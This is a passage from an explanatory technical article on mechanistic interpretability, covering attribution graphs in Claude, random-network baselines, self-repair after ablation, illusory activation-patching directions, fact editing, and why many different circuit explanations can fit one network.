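Claude's neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers derived their hypotheses from a substitute they trained for part of the model. The substitute approximates the outputs of Claude's neuron layers but computes them from millions of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to the others and to the output. They then removed the weak contributions and grouped similar features.

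One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to activate features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. According to the graph, Claude works out the state as an intermediate step, although "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

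This is only a hypothesis about Claude, because the substitute may reach the same answer differently. In a companion paper on the method, a substitute for a smaller model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. Lindsey and colleagues therefore intervened on the original model. Claude gave other state capitals instead of "Austin" when they suppressed the Texas features, and tended to answer "Texas" when they suppressed the features for capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

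The Sacramento result is the strongest evidence, for the same reason as the 14 in the adding network. Random damage might well have stopped the model from outputting "Austin", but it would be very unlikely to make the model output "Sacramento" instead. The experiment doesn't show that the graph is complete, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

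### Comparison with random networks

An explanation can pass a test by luck, or because the test is too easy. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis covered thousands of small regions, some of which matched the photographs by chance, and it had not corrected for this.

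*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems, and proposes running the same analysis on networks with random weights. These have learned nothing, so any explanation the analysis finds in them is spurious. If we test B random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is low enough to meet the usual threshold of 0.05.

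In one experiment, researchers trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using BERT's activations. At every layer, the probes did much better than guessing. But at no layer did they do significantly better than probes of the same kind trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network still passes on information about which words are in a review, and a probe can use words like "awful" directly.

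In a second experiment, probes predicted each word's part of speech. Only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. The comparison measures what the trained layers add, so the other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is available from the words themselves.

The researchers also trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small language model, Pythia-160M. The representations of the place names accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation before any layer had processed them. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the last layer. The trained model's last layers did significantly better than the random ones, so the model learns something about geography in its layers, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

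Experiments with interventions need controls too. Examples include the random directions in *Amnesic Probing*, the random circuits in the benchmark, and a GPT-2 with random weights in Vig and colleagues' study of gender bias.

### What is random when every run is exact

Each run of the model gives an exact result, but a score such as interchange intervention accuracy still needs a margin of error because it averages over a random sample of prompts and interventions. The simple formula for that margin is invalid if researchers watch the results come in and stop when they seem clear. Asiaee therefore uses *confidence sequences*, which are intervals that remain valid however often researchers check the results.

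The more efficient of his two versions works like a series of bets. For each possible value m of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. If m is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching £20. If the gambler reaches £20, we can reject m. The interval contains the values we have not yet rejected. It shrinks quickly when the scores vary little, because the gambler can then win steadily against wrong values.

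Asiaee applied this to GPT-2 on the indirect-object task. He restored groups of attention heads while the model ran on corrupted prompts and measured how much of the normal logit difference came back, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Heads restored | Average recovery | Tests to establish at least 0.90 | Tests to establish at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
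| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

With a simpler confidence sequence, the 13-head circuit needed 1,875 tests to reach the 0.90 threshold and had not reached 0.95 after 2,000.

The three heads in the first row are name movers, which act near the end of the computation. As in the "Nobel Peace" example, restoring such late components brings back most of the behaviour even though they are only the last step of the explanation. The statistics show that the recovery is high, but not that the three heads fully explain the task. Asiaee acknowledges that his method can reliably estimate a score but cannot determine whether the score captures the right causal structure.

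The choice of interventions can matter more than the margin of error. Asiaee also tested a compressed version of a network that recognises handwritten digits, treating the smaller network as an explanation of the original. He swapped some of the smaller network's activations between two images, made the corresponding swaps in the original, and checked whether the two networks still agreed. They agreed 98.4 per cent of the time when each neuron's activation had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but only 55.9 per cent of the time when the chance was 50 per cent.

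## How can an exact intervention still mislead?

An intervention on a network shows exactly what that change does, but researchers usually want to know something else, such as what a component does when nobody interferes with it. A component can have a large effect on a behaviour without being its only cause, as Joshi and colleagues warned in their refusal example. Removing an important component may also have little effect, because other parts of the network may make up for its loss.

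### Self-repair

In GPT-2's name task, other heads took over when researchers removed the three main name movers. McGrath and colleagues described this kind of compensation in 2023 with a toy equation:

y = x + f(x, u)

Here u is the input, x is a component that normally equals u, and f is a later component. If we remove x by setting it to 0, two choices of f leave the output unchanged:

erasure: f = −x

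self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

For the input u = 5, the two networks behave as follows:

| Network | Normal run | After do(x = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | x = 5, f = −5, y = 0 | x = 0, f = 0, y = 0 |
| Self-repair | x = 5, f = 0, y = 5 | x = 0, f = 5, y = 5 |

Removing x has no effect on y in either network, and that measurement is correct. But x adds 5 to the output in both normal runs. In the first network, f always cancels this contribution, and in the second, f replaces it when x is removed.

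McGrath and colleagues looked for these patterns in their 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using the 1,209 factual prompts. Because every layer adds to the same running total, they could calculate how much each one contributed directly to the score of the model's top answer. They then ablated one layer at a time and recalculated the contributions of the later layers. For most prompts and layers, the ablation lowered the score by less than the layer's direct contribution. We would expect it to lower the score by at least that much, since it may also break later layers that use the ablated layer's output.

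Some later attention layers contributed more after the ablation. Late layers of neurons, which often lower the top answer's score, lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92 per cent of the variance in the downstream changes. Almost all of the response there came from neurons that had been lowering the answer's score.

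The researchers who found the backup heads in GPT-2 suspected that the heads arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They defined self-repair as

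self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair has made up the other 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in several families of models, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so the model did better without the head.

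Part of the effect came from a step that many researchers treat as a technicality. Before a language model calculates its scores, it divides the running total by a number S that is proportional to the total's size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, which reduces S to S′ and magnifies everything that remains:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

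Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half of the 0.5 lost, even though no other component has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct contribution on average, but they call this figure a rough indication.

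They doubted that self-repair had a single explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that it does in their October preprint, *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. The three propose that the components that seem to compensate after an ablation are counterweights, which were already opposing the removed component in the intact model. This mechanism is closer to erasure in the toy equation than to self-repair.

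Removing a component completely cannot distinguish a backup that switches on from a counterweight that relaxes. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the removed signal. They gave four language models true and false statements and found one or two neurons in each that carried over half of the model's preference for the right verdict. They called the signal's normal strength λ = 1. At λ = 0 the neuron no longer distinguishes true from false, and at λ = −1 it has the value from the opposite statement. If a later component switches on as a backup, its contribution should stay flat and then rise at some point as λ falls. If it is a counterweight, its contribution should follow a straight line:

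contribution = own + γ × λ

In an invented example, a component with own = 1 and γ = −3 lowers the right verdict's score by 2 in the normal model but raises it by 1 when the signal is gone.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9 per cent of each component's range. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation that was checked. On GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed a line, and all seven were counterweights.

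The evidence covers two narrow tasks, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components because they promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Their result is a good reason to doubt that networks contain inactive backup components, but a different selection could include a different share of components that counteract the others.

In practice, researchers can look for compensation by measuring components again after an ablation. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, compare each head's ablation effect with the main heads present and with them removed:

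score of a head = size of its effect without the main heads − size of its effect with them

In their tests on GPT-2, removing the three main name movers lowered the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57. Their method ranked the eight known backup heads above the other heads 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that looked only at the intact model and 50 per cent for guessing. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, their method's score fell to about 40 per cent, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on the amount of damage.

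The researcher must already know which heads are the main ones. The score also counts only increases, so it could miss a component that opposes the main heads if that opposition falls to zero when they are removed.

Self-repair can make ablation underestimate the effects of components, but this is a limited problem for finding circuits. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out. Researchers may wrongly include or leave out borderline components.

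### Activations that no input produces

An intervention can also make a component look important when the model does not use it. Distributed alignment search looks for a direction in activation space along which a swap changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a swap can succeed by switching on a pathway that is normally inactive. Their toy network copies its input:

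h₁ = x

h₂ = 0

h₃ = x

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The input reaches the output through h₃. Changing h₁ does nothing. Changing h₂ would alter the output, but h₂ is 0 for every input. Now take the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes h₁ and h₂, and patch along it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1:

(1, 0, 1) → (3, 2, 1)

y = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5

The output changes from 1 to 5, as it would if v carried the input. Patching h₁ alone or h₂ alone leaves the output at 1. The combined patch changes the output because h₁ differs between the two runs, and moving along v converts that difference into a change in h₂. This sets h₂ to 2, a value no input could produce.

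This can happen in real networks. In GPT-2 small, each layer's 3,072 neurons pass on only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of their activation space have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the two names in the name task. They searched both among the neurons of layer 8, which earlier work had found to play little part in the task, and in the running total after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A figure above 100 per cent means the average preference reversed.

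| What they patched | Neurons in layer 8 | Running total after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

For the direction among the neurons, most of the effect depended on a part that cannot influence the output by itself, and patching all the neurons slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the running total passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, so that the layer contained nothing learned about names, and could still find a direction with an even stronger effect than the first.

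Some of the researchers who developed distributed alignment search rejected the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied the check in the table's second row to h₃, the direction that carries the input in the toy network. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction would count as an illusion under this check.

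This counterexample depends on the vector's length, which is only 0.45. If we rescale it to length 1, as a patch along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 and h₃ passes. But v passes too, because the toy network has a single output, fed by only one direction. The toy network is too simple to show whether the check works. Makelov and colleagues call its distinction between genuine and illusory directions artificial, since a rotation of the hidden layer would swap them.

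On GPT-2, the two groups' measurements agree closely. Swapping the direction among the neurons made the model choose the other name only about 4 per cent of the time, while swapping the direction in the running total did so 70 to 75 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues take the 4 per cent to mean that the search found nothing, so there is no illusion to explain. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components produce the answer together, and that one which removes almost half of the preference for the right name is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. Wu and colleagues object to that measure because it is a ratio. If the probability of the right name dropped from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent, the preference would fall by half with no visible change in behaviour.

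Requiring a high success rate on new examples would have ruled out the direction among GPT-2's neurons, but not v in the toy network, where every swap gives the predicted answer. To judge v, we need to know whether the patched activations resemble natural ones.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, tested three common kinds of intervention, including a version of distributed alignment search, and found that all three produced activations that differed measurably from the model's natural ones. Simple geometry makes this likely. If a network's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

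Some of these departures are harmless. If later layers respond only to whether a number is positive, changing it from 2 to 7 makes no difference, even if 7 never occurs alongside the other activations. Grant and colleagues constructed a small network in which the departure does matter. It assigns an input to class A if three units add up to more than zero. A researcher tries to turn class B inputs into class A by adding the average difference between the classes to their activations:

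| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, both inputs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first input, plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second input, plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention works on both inputs if we judge by the total. For the first input, however, it works only through unit 3, which no natural input activates. The network now gives the answer for class A, but not in the way it normally recognises class A. Grant and colleagues also show that an intervention like this can look harmless in one context and cause an unexpected answer in another.

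Their remedy adds a penalty to distributed alignment search. The penalty grows as a patched activation moves away from the average of natural activations that have the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty made the patched activations more natural without reducing the success rate. In simulated data, the directions found with the penalty also worked better on classes the search had not covered. Grant and colleagues warn that making activations more natural reduces the risk of using a hidden pathway but does not remove it. They also have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones. Researchers can at least check whether a patch activates units that are inactive on natural inputs.

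### The choice of ablation

Zero, mean and resample ablation can give different results for the same component. Ahmad and colleagues put them on one scale with the λ from their experiments:

λ = 2 × (midpoint − new activation) / (activation on the opposite input − activation on this input)

We can apply this to the component from the agreement example whose activation is 10.5 for singular subjects and 9.5 for plural ones. The midpoint is 10.

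| Replacement | New activation | λ for a singular prompt | λ for a plural prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Resample, from a singular input | 10.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Resample, from a plural input | 9.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Zero | 0 | −20 | 20 |

Researchers could each ablate this component correctly and still report different effects, depending on the value they substitute for its activation. Mean ablation removes the signal. Resampling preserves or reverses it, depending on which input supplies the new value. Zero ablation pushes the activation twenty times as far from the midpoint as any natural input does, and always towards the plural side.

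Rushing and Nanda saw such a difference in a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, where only the final rescaling could compensate for the ablation. With zero ablation, the correct token's score sometimes rose even though the head had been contributing to it. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the scale fixed during ablation.

Scores for whole circuits have the same weakness. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders reported in 2024 that faithfulness scores are sensitive to apparently minor details of the method, such as the replacement value and whether researchers replace whole components or only the connections between them. A published score therefore depends on both the circuit and the test method, so we cannot safely compare circuits tested in different ways. Benchmarks that apply one procedure to every circuit make the comparison fair, but a different procedure might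 rank the circuits differently.

Li and Janson proposed *optimal ablation* in the same year. It replaces an activation with the constant that least harms the model's performance. Suppose a component outputs 1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, and later layers use only its square, which is always 1. Mean ablation sets the output to 0, so the square becomes 0 and the model may fail. The component would then look important, although the model never used the difference between its two values. Optimal ablation sets the output to 1 or −1, which does no damage. It thus measures the effect of losing the component's information without the added damage from a badly chosen value. However, finding the constant takes an additional search, and the component may never produce that constant itself.

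Ahmad and colleagues vary λ and report the whole response. This requires pairs of inputs that differ only in the property of interest, which are easy to write for true and false statements but hard to find for most text.

### Finding a fact and editing it

Even with a suitable ablation and natural activations, an experiment may answer a different question from the one we care about. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced *causal tracing* to find where a language model recalls a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They scrambled the model's representation of the subject's name, restored the original activations one place at a time, and looked for the places where this brought back the answer "Paris". They also introduced ROME, a method that edits one layer's weights so that the model answers, say, "Rome" instead. Tracing seemed a natural way to choose which layers to edit.

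In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that tracing results do not predict which layer is best to edit. ROME could work well in layers where, according to tracing, the model did not store the fact.

These findings are compatible because tracing finds the layers that produced an answer, whereas editing can change the answer through a layer that had no part in producing it. Suppose layer 15 adds 4 to the score of "Paris" and layer 20 adds nothing to the score of "Paris" or "Rome". Tracing would correctly pick out layer 15, but we could still make the model answer "Rome" by editing layer 20 to add 5 to the score of "Rome".

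Makelov and colleagues gave a more detailed explanation later in 2023. ROME changes a layer's output weights W to

W′ = W + abᵀ

where a and b are vectors. For neuron activations z, the edit adds (b · z) × a to the layer's output. The vector b determines how strongly the edit responds to a given subject, and a pushes the model towards the new answer. This is very similar to patching along one direction, where one part of the direction responds to the input and another part affects the output.

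They tested the similarity in GPT2-XL and found that intervening along a single direction could closely approximate ROME's edits across a wide range of middle layers. They measured success with a rewrite score, which is 0 if the new answer becomes no more likely and 1 if it becomes certain. When they removed the disconnected part of each direction, every score fell below 0.001. The interventions had relied on a dormant pathway, like v in the toy network. Such pathways probably exist in many layers, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the edited layer held the fact.

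A related experiment in the same paper searched for a new direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues criticise it because a direction fitted to one pair may do nothing more general than return the other fact's answer. This criticism is weaker for the comparison with ROME, because those directions came from edits that another method had produced.

Makelov and colleagues cite 2023 work which found that editing one fact in a model often fails to change the facts that should follow from it. After an edit, a model might answer "Rome" when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in, but still answer "France" when asked which country. To find out whether tracing helps with edits that carry over to related facts, researchers would have to score the edits on those facts as well as on the original prompt.

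## Why do exact effects not yield a single correct explanation?

Even if researchers could measure every effect inside a network without interference from self-repair or unnatural activations, they still wouldn't have an explanation. The program already specifies the causal graph, but this graph has billions of unlabeled parameters, and almost every activation affects almost everything computed after it. *The Tangled Web They Weave* notes that intervening on single neurons links each one to all the neurons downstream, which only reproduces the network's architecture. An explanation has to omit most of this detail and name what remains, and there is usually more than one way to do so.

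### A microprocessor with no unknown parts

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether the methods of neuroscience could explain a system that engineers already understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles, including its roughly 3,500 transistors and all their connections. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

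They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. A little under half of the removals made no difference, and a similar number stopped all three games. Some of the remaining removals stopped only one game. Each transistor contributes to some simple operation, such as adding two digits, and one game may depend on an operation the other two don't need. Neuroscientists often infer what a brain area does from what an animal can't do without it. The same inference would be wrong here, because it would make a transistor whose loss stops only Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor", and the chip has no such part.

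Jonas and Kording also recorded the transistors' activity and analysed it as if it came from neurons. Some transistors seemed tuned to the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although they had no direct role in setting it. The analyses found real structure but did not reveal the organisation an engineer would describe, in which registers store numbers and a unit does arithmetic.

The removal experiments measured effects correctly but lacked a good set of variables. An interchange intervention might have done better, because a researcher who suspected that certain transistors stored a number could replace their state with one from another moment and predict the result. But to suspect this, the researcher would already need the idea of a register.

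### The choice of variables

Nobody designed the internal variables of a trained network, so researchers have to choose them. *The Tangled Web They Weave* describes a network that sorts points on a plane into four quadrants. If we take the signs of the coordinates x and y as the features, a neuron that computes max(0, x) responds to one feature, and a neuron that computes max(0, x + y) responds to a mixture of both. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the second neuron responds to one feature and the first to a mixture. The weights are the same in both descriptions, and the paper concludes that any assignment of meaning is "necessarily ours".

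The choice is harder when a network represents more features than it has neurons, which researchers call *superposition*. Each feature gets its own direction in activation space, and the features share neurons. This works as long as few features are active at once. For example, two neurons can hold three features:

| Active feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
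| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can measure how far the activations point in each feature's direction and set negative results to 0. If only B is active, the measurements are 0 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. If A and B are both active, they interfere, and the measurement for each is only 0.5.

Setting neuron 1 to zero erases A completely and weakens B and C by a quarter. That is the exact effect of the neuron, but we learn little from it about any one feature. To intervene on A alone, we would have to know the directions of all three features, and we aren't given those along with the two neurons.

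Sparse autoencoders are one attempt to find such directions. Joshi and colleagues caution that many different sets of features can reconstruct a model's activations about equally well, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that the model uses those features.

An explanation can describe a network's states instead of its components and connections. Barez and colleagues mention work from the 1990s that sorted a network's activations into a few states and described the network as a machine that moves between them as it reads a sentence.

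### Counting the explanations that pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations of one network pass the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

They first searched for circuits by deleting everything outside a candidate and testing whether the circuit alone still computed XOR. They found 85 that did so perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, about 45,500 in total.

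They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. They tried only two algorithms for XOR, and both reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent. There were 159 different ways to match them to the network.

A network that adds three numbers in a single step shows how two algorithms can both pass:

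output = h₁ + h₂ + h₃

Each of h₁, h₂ and h₃ is a copy of one input. One explanation is that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third, with h₁ and h₂ together standing for the partial sum. Another is that it adds the last two numbers first, with h₂ and h₃ standing for the partial sum. We run the network on [1, 3, 5] and copy in activations from a run on [4, 5, 6]. The first explanation predicts 9 + 5 = 14 when we copy h₁ and h₂, and the second predicts 1 + 11 = 12 when we copy h₂ and h₃. Both predictions are right, and would be for any other numbers, even though the network never adds two of the numbers before the third.

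The number of explanations rose quickly with the size of the network. As Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match for an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

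The totals are lower bounds, because the search skipped the larger circuits and considered only gates held by a single neuron. But they also exaggerate the disagreement. Two circuits count as different if they differ by one connection, so the 85 circuits represent fewer than 85 distinct ideas about how the network computes XOR. Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

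Real models may be less ambiguous because each of their neurons has to serve more tasks. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell as gates were added, up to four, and did not change significantly after that. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They acknowledge that these networks are far from large language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

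### Matching any network to any algorithm

In these experiments, each variable of an algorithm had to correspond to particular neurons. Distributed alignment search also allows a variable to correspond to a direction across many neurons. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function, however complicated.

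We can see the answer in a network that computes XOR with one inner activation:

h = 2a + b

output = 1 if h is between 0.5 and 2.5, and 0 otherwise

One explanation is that the network computes "either input is 1" and "both inputs are 1", and outputs 1 if the first is true and the second false. Another is that it computes "only a is 1" and "only b is 1", and outputs 1 if at least one of them is true. A lookup table can match both explanations to h:

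| h | Inputs that produce it | Output | First explanation (either, both) | Second explanation (only a, only b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a = 0, b = 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | a = 0, b = 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | a = 1, b = 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | a = 1, b = 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 4 | None | 0 | 0, 1 | Not needed |
| 1.5 | None | 1 | Not needed | 1, 1 |

We can test the first explanation by running the network on a = 0, b = 0 and copying in the value of "both" from a = 1, b = 1. This makes "both" 1 and "either" 0, a combination that no input produces. Under the first explanation, the output should be 0. In the table, this combination corresponds to the spare value h = 4, and the network does output 0 there. The second explanation passes every swap in the same way, with h = 1.5 as its spare value. Both explanations pass because we chose spare values that we knew would give the right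 output.

Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists for any algorithm that solves the same task as the network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
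- The network solves the task.

The second assumption ensures that the map can recover the input from the activations, and the third ensures that it can always produce an activation that gives the predicted output. The theorem shows that the map exists, but not that researchers could learn it from a limited number of examples.

In practice, researchers can often match an algorithm to a model that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested this on the name task with models from the Pythia family, using a reversible neural network as the map. Their algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded whether the two names came in the same order both times. The map achieved perfect accuracy even on untrained models with random weights. Of the fully trained models, only the two larger ones could do the task, but the map also matched the algorithm to the smaller ones, though less accurately.

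In another task, the researchers tested an algorithm that copies its first input to an inner variable, but no kind of map worked. Accuracy stayed around 50 per cent, probably because the maps were too small to learn what is possible according to the theorem.

### Restricting the map and testing it on new inputs

One response is to allow only maps that use straight directions, as the original form of distributed alignment search does. On the largest Pythia model, these simpler maps became more accurate during training roughly in step with the model's own ability, while the most complex map scored almost perfectly from the start. This makes the restriction look sensible, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify that intuition formally, and some features in real networks do not seem to lie along straight directions. The simple maps also sometimes scored higher than the model on the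 task, so they too may have learned part of the task.

The same doubt applies to the 2025 competition entry that added a non-linear step to distributed alignment search. Running its map on a network with random weights would help show whether the higher accuracy came from the model or from the map.

Another response is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to learn it. The flexible maps passed on new sentences with familiar names, but their accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues tested them with entirely different names. A map that captured how the model represents the order of names should not depend on which names they are, so the low accuracy is good evidence that the maps had memorised something about the examples.

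Philosophers have faced a similar problem. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that even a rock carries out every simple computation if any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write that such arguments persuaded many people that a computational explanation needs stricter criteria, and they think the best way to study which mappings to admit is to ask how well the resulting explanations predict and generalise.

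### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

Even if everyone agreed to prefer the smallest circuit that passes a test, finding it could be impossible in practice. Testing one set of attention heads takes only a few forward passes, but the 144 heads in GPT-2 small form 2¹⁴⁴ (about 2 × 10⁴³) possible sets, which is too many to test.

Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied whether a cleverer search could avoid this in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024). They proved that, for simple layered networks, many versions of the problem are NP-hard or harder, so no method can solve every case quickly unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Several versions stay hard even if we limit certain properties of the network or accept an approximate answer.

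These results cover the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. But a researcher who finds a small circuit with a fast method usually cannot confirm that it is the smallest.

Adolfi and colleagues also identified easier goals. One is to find a circuit that works and contains at least one component it cannot do without. We can do this by removing components from the full network in a fixed order until the behaviour fails, then putting back the last component removed. With 144 heads this takes at most 144 tests, or about eight if we repeatedly halve the range in which the failure must occur. The result depends on the order of removal. If either of two heads can do the job alone, the circuit will contain whichever one we try to remove last.

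### Counterfactuals about activations and about concepts

Joshi and colleagues claim that most counterfactuals about language models can't be verified without controlled supervision. This seems at odds with how easily anyone with the weights can rerun a model with one activation changed.

In one of Joshi and colleagues' examples, a model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and answers "Paris". The question is what it would have answered if its activations at layer 5 had been those it computes for "The Colosseum is in". Joshi and colleagues say that patching performs only the middle step of the three-step procedure for counterfactuals, which is changing the activations. They think the first step, inferring the outside inputs, and the last, recomputing the outcome, require a structural causal model that patching does not provide.

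For this question, the program is that structural causal model. The only outside input to a forward pass is the prompt, which we have, so we don't need to infer anything. Running the later layers gives the exact probabilities of the next word and, if we saved the sampler's random numbers, the word itself.

However, the exact answer may be of little interest. If the two prompts have the same number of tokens and we replace everything layer 5 passes on, the later layers receive what they would have received from the Colosseum prompt. The model must then answer as it does for the Colosseum. The same would happen at any layer.

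We usually want to know the effect of changing a concept. For example, we might ask what the model would have answered if it had represented the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome. This question doesn't specify what stays the same. The country might change to Italy along with the city, or remain France. The tower might keep its iron frame and its date of construction. Each choice requires a different change to the activations. We need to know which choice to make and which activations represent only the city, and we can't determine either by rerunning the model.

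Controlled supervision can help with the second. If every prompt about Rome is also about Italy, we have no basis for separating the city from the country. Comparing prompts about Rome and Milan would give us one, because the city changes while the country stays the same. Similarly, Joshi and colleagues say we can't test whether sentiment varies independently of topic unless we see cases where one changes without the other.

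So their claim is too strong for activations but right for most concepts. They partly allow for this, since one of their open questions is when activation patching gives the same answer as a true counterfactual.

### How papers word their claims

Papers can also overstate what an experiment has established. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims with what the methods supported. In 41 per cent of cases, the wording was one of Pearl's levels too high. Typically, a paper had used patching to find a set of components that affects a behaviour and called it "the circuit", as if there were no other. In another 12 per cent, the wording was two levels too high, as when a paper used a probe to read a property from activations and wrote that the model "encodes" it. Overstatement was as common in the body of papers as in abstracts, so lack of space does not explain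 it.

The percentages depend heavily on who does the grading. Claude Opus 4.5 did the main grading with human oversight, and when it graded the claims again with one fixed prompt, the share with a gap fell from 53.5 to 41.9 per cent. Across the seven language models that repeated the exercise, the share ranged from 34 to 66 per cent. Their agreement on how strongly a claim was worded was 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had set a threshold of 0.6 in advance. A check of 43 claims against the original papers led to corrections in 16 per cent of them.

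The grading also treated "may encode" the same as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how readers could interpret the wording, and that overly strong wording does not make a finding wrong. Several other groups had replicated the results of one paper with such wording.

### Whether a useful explanation is enough

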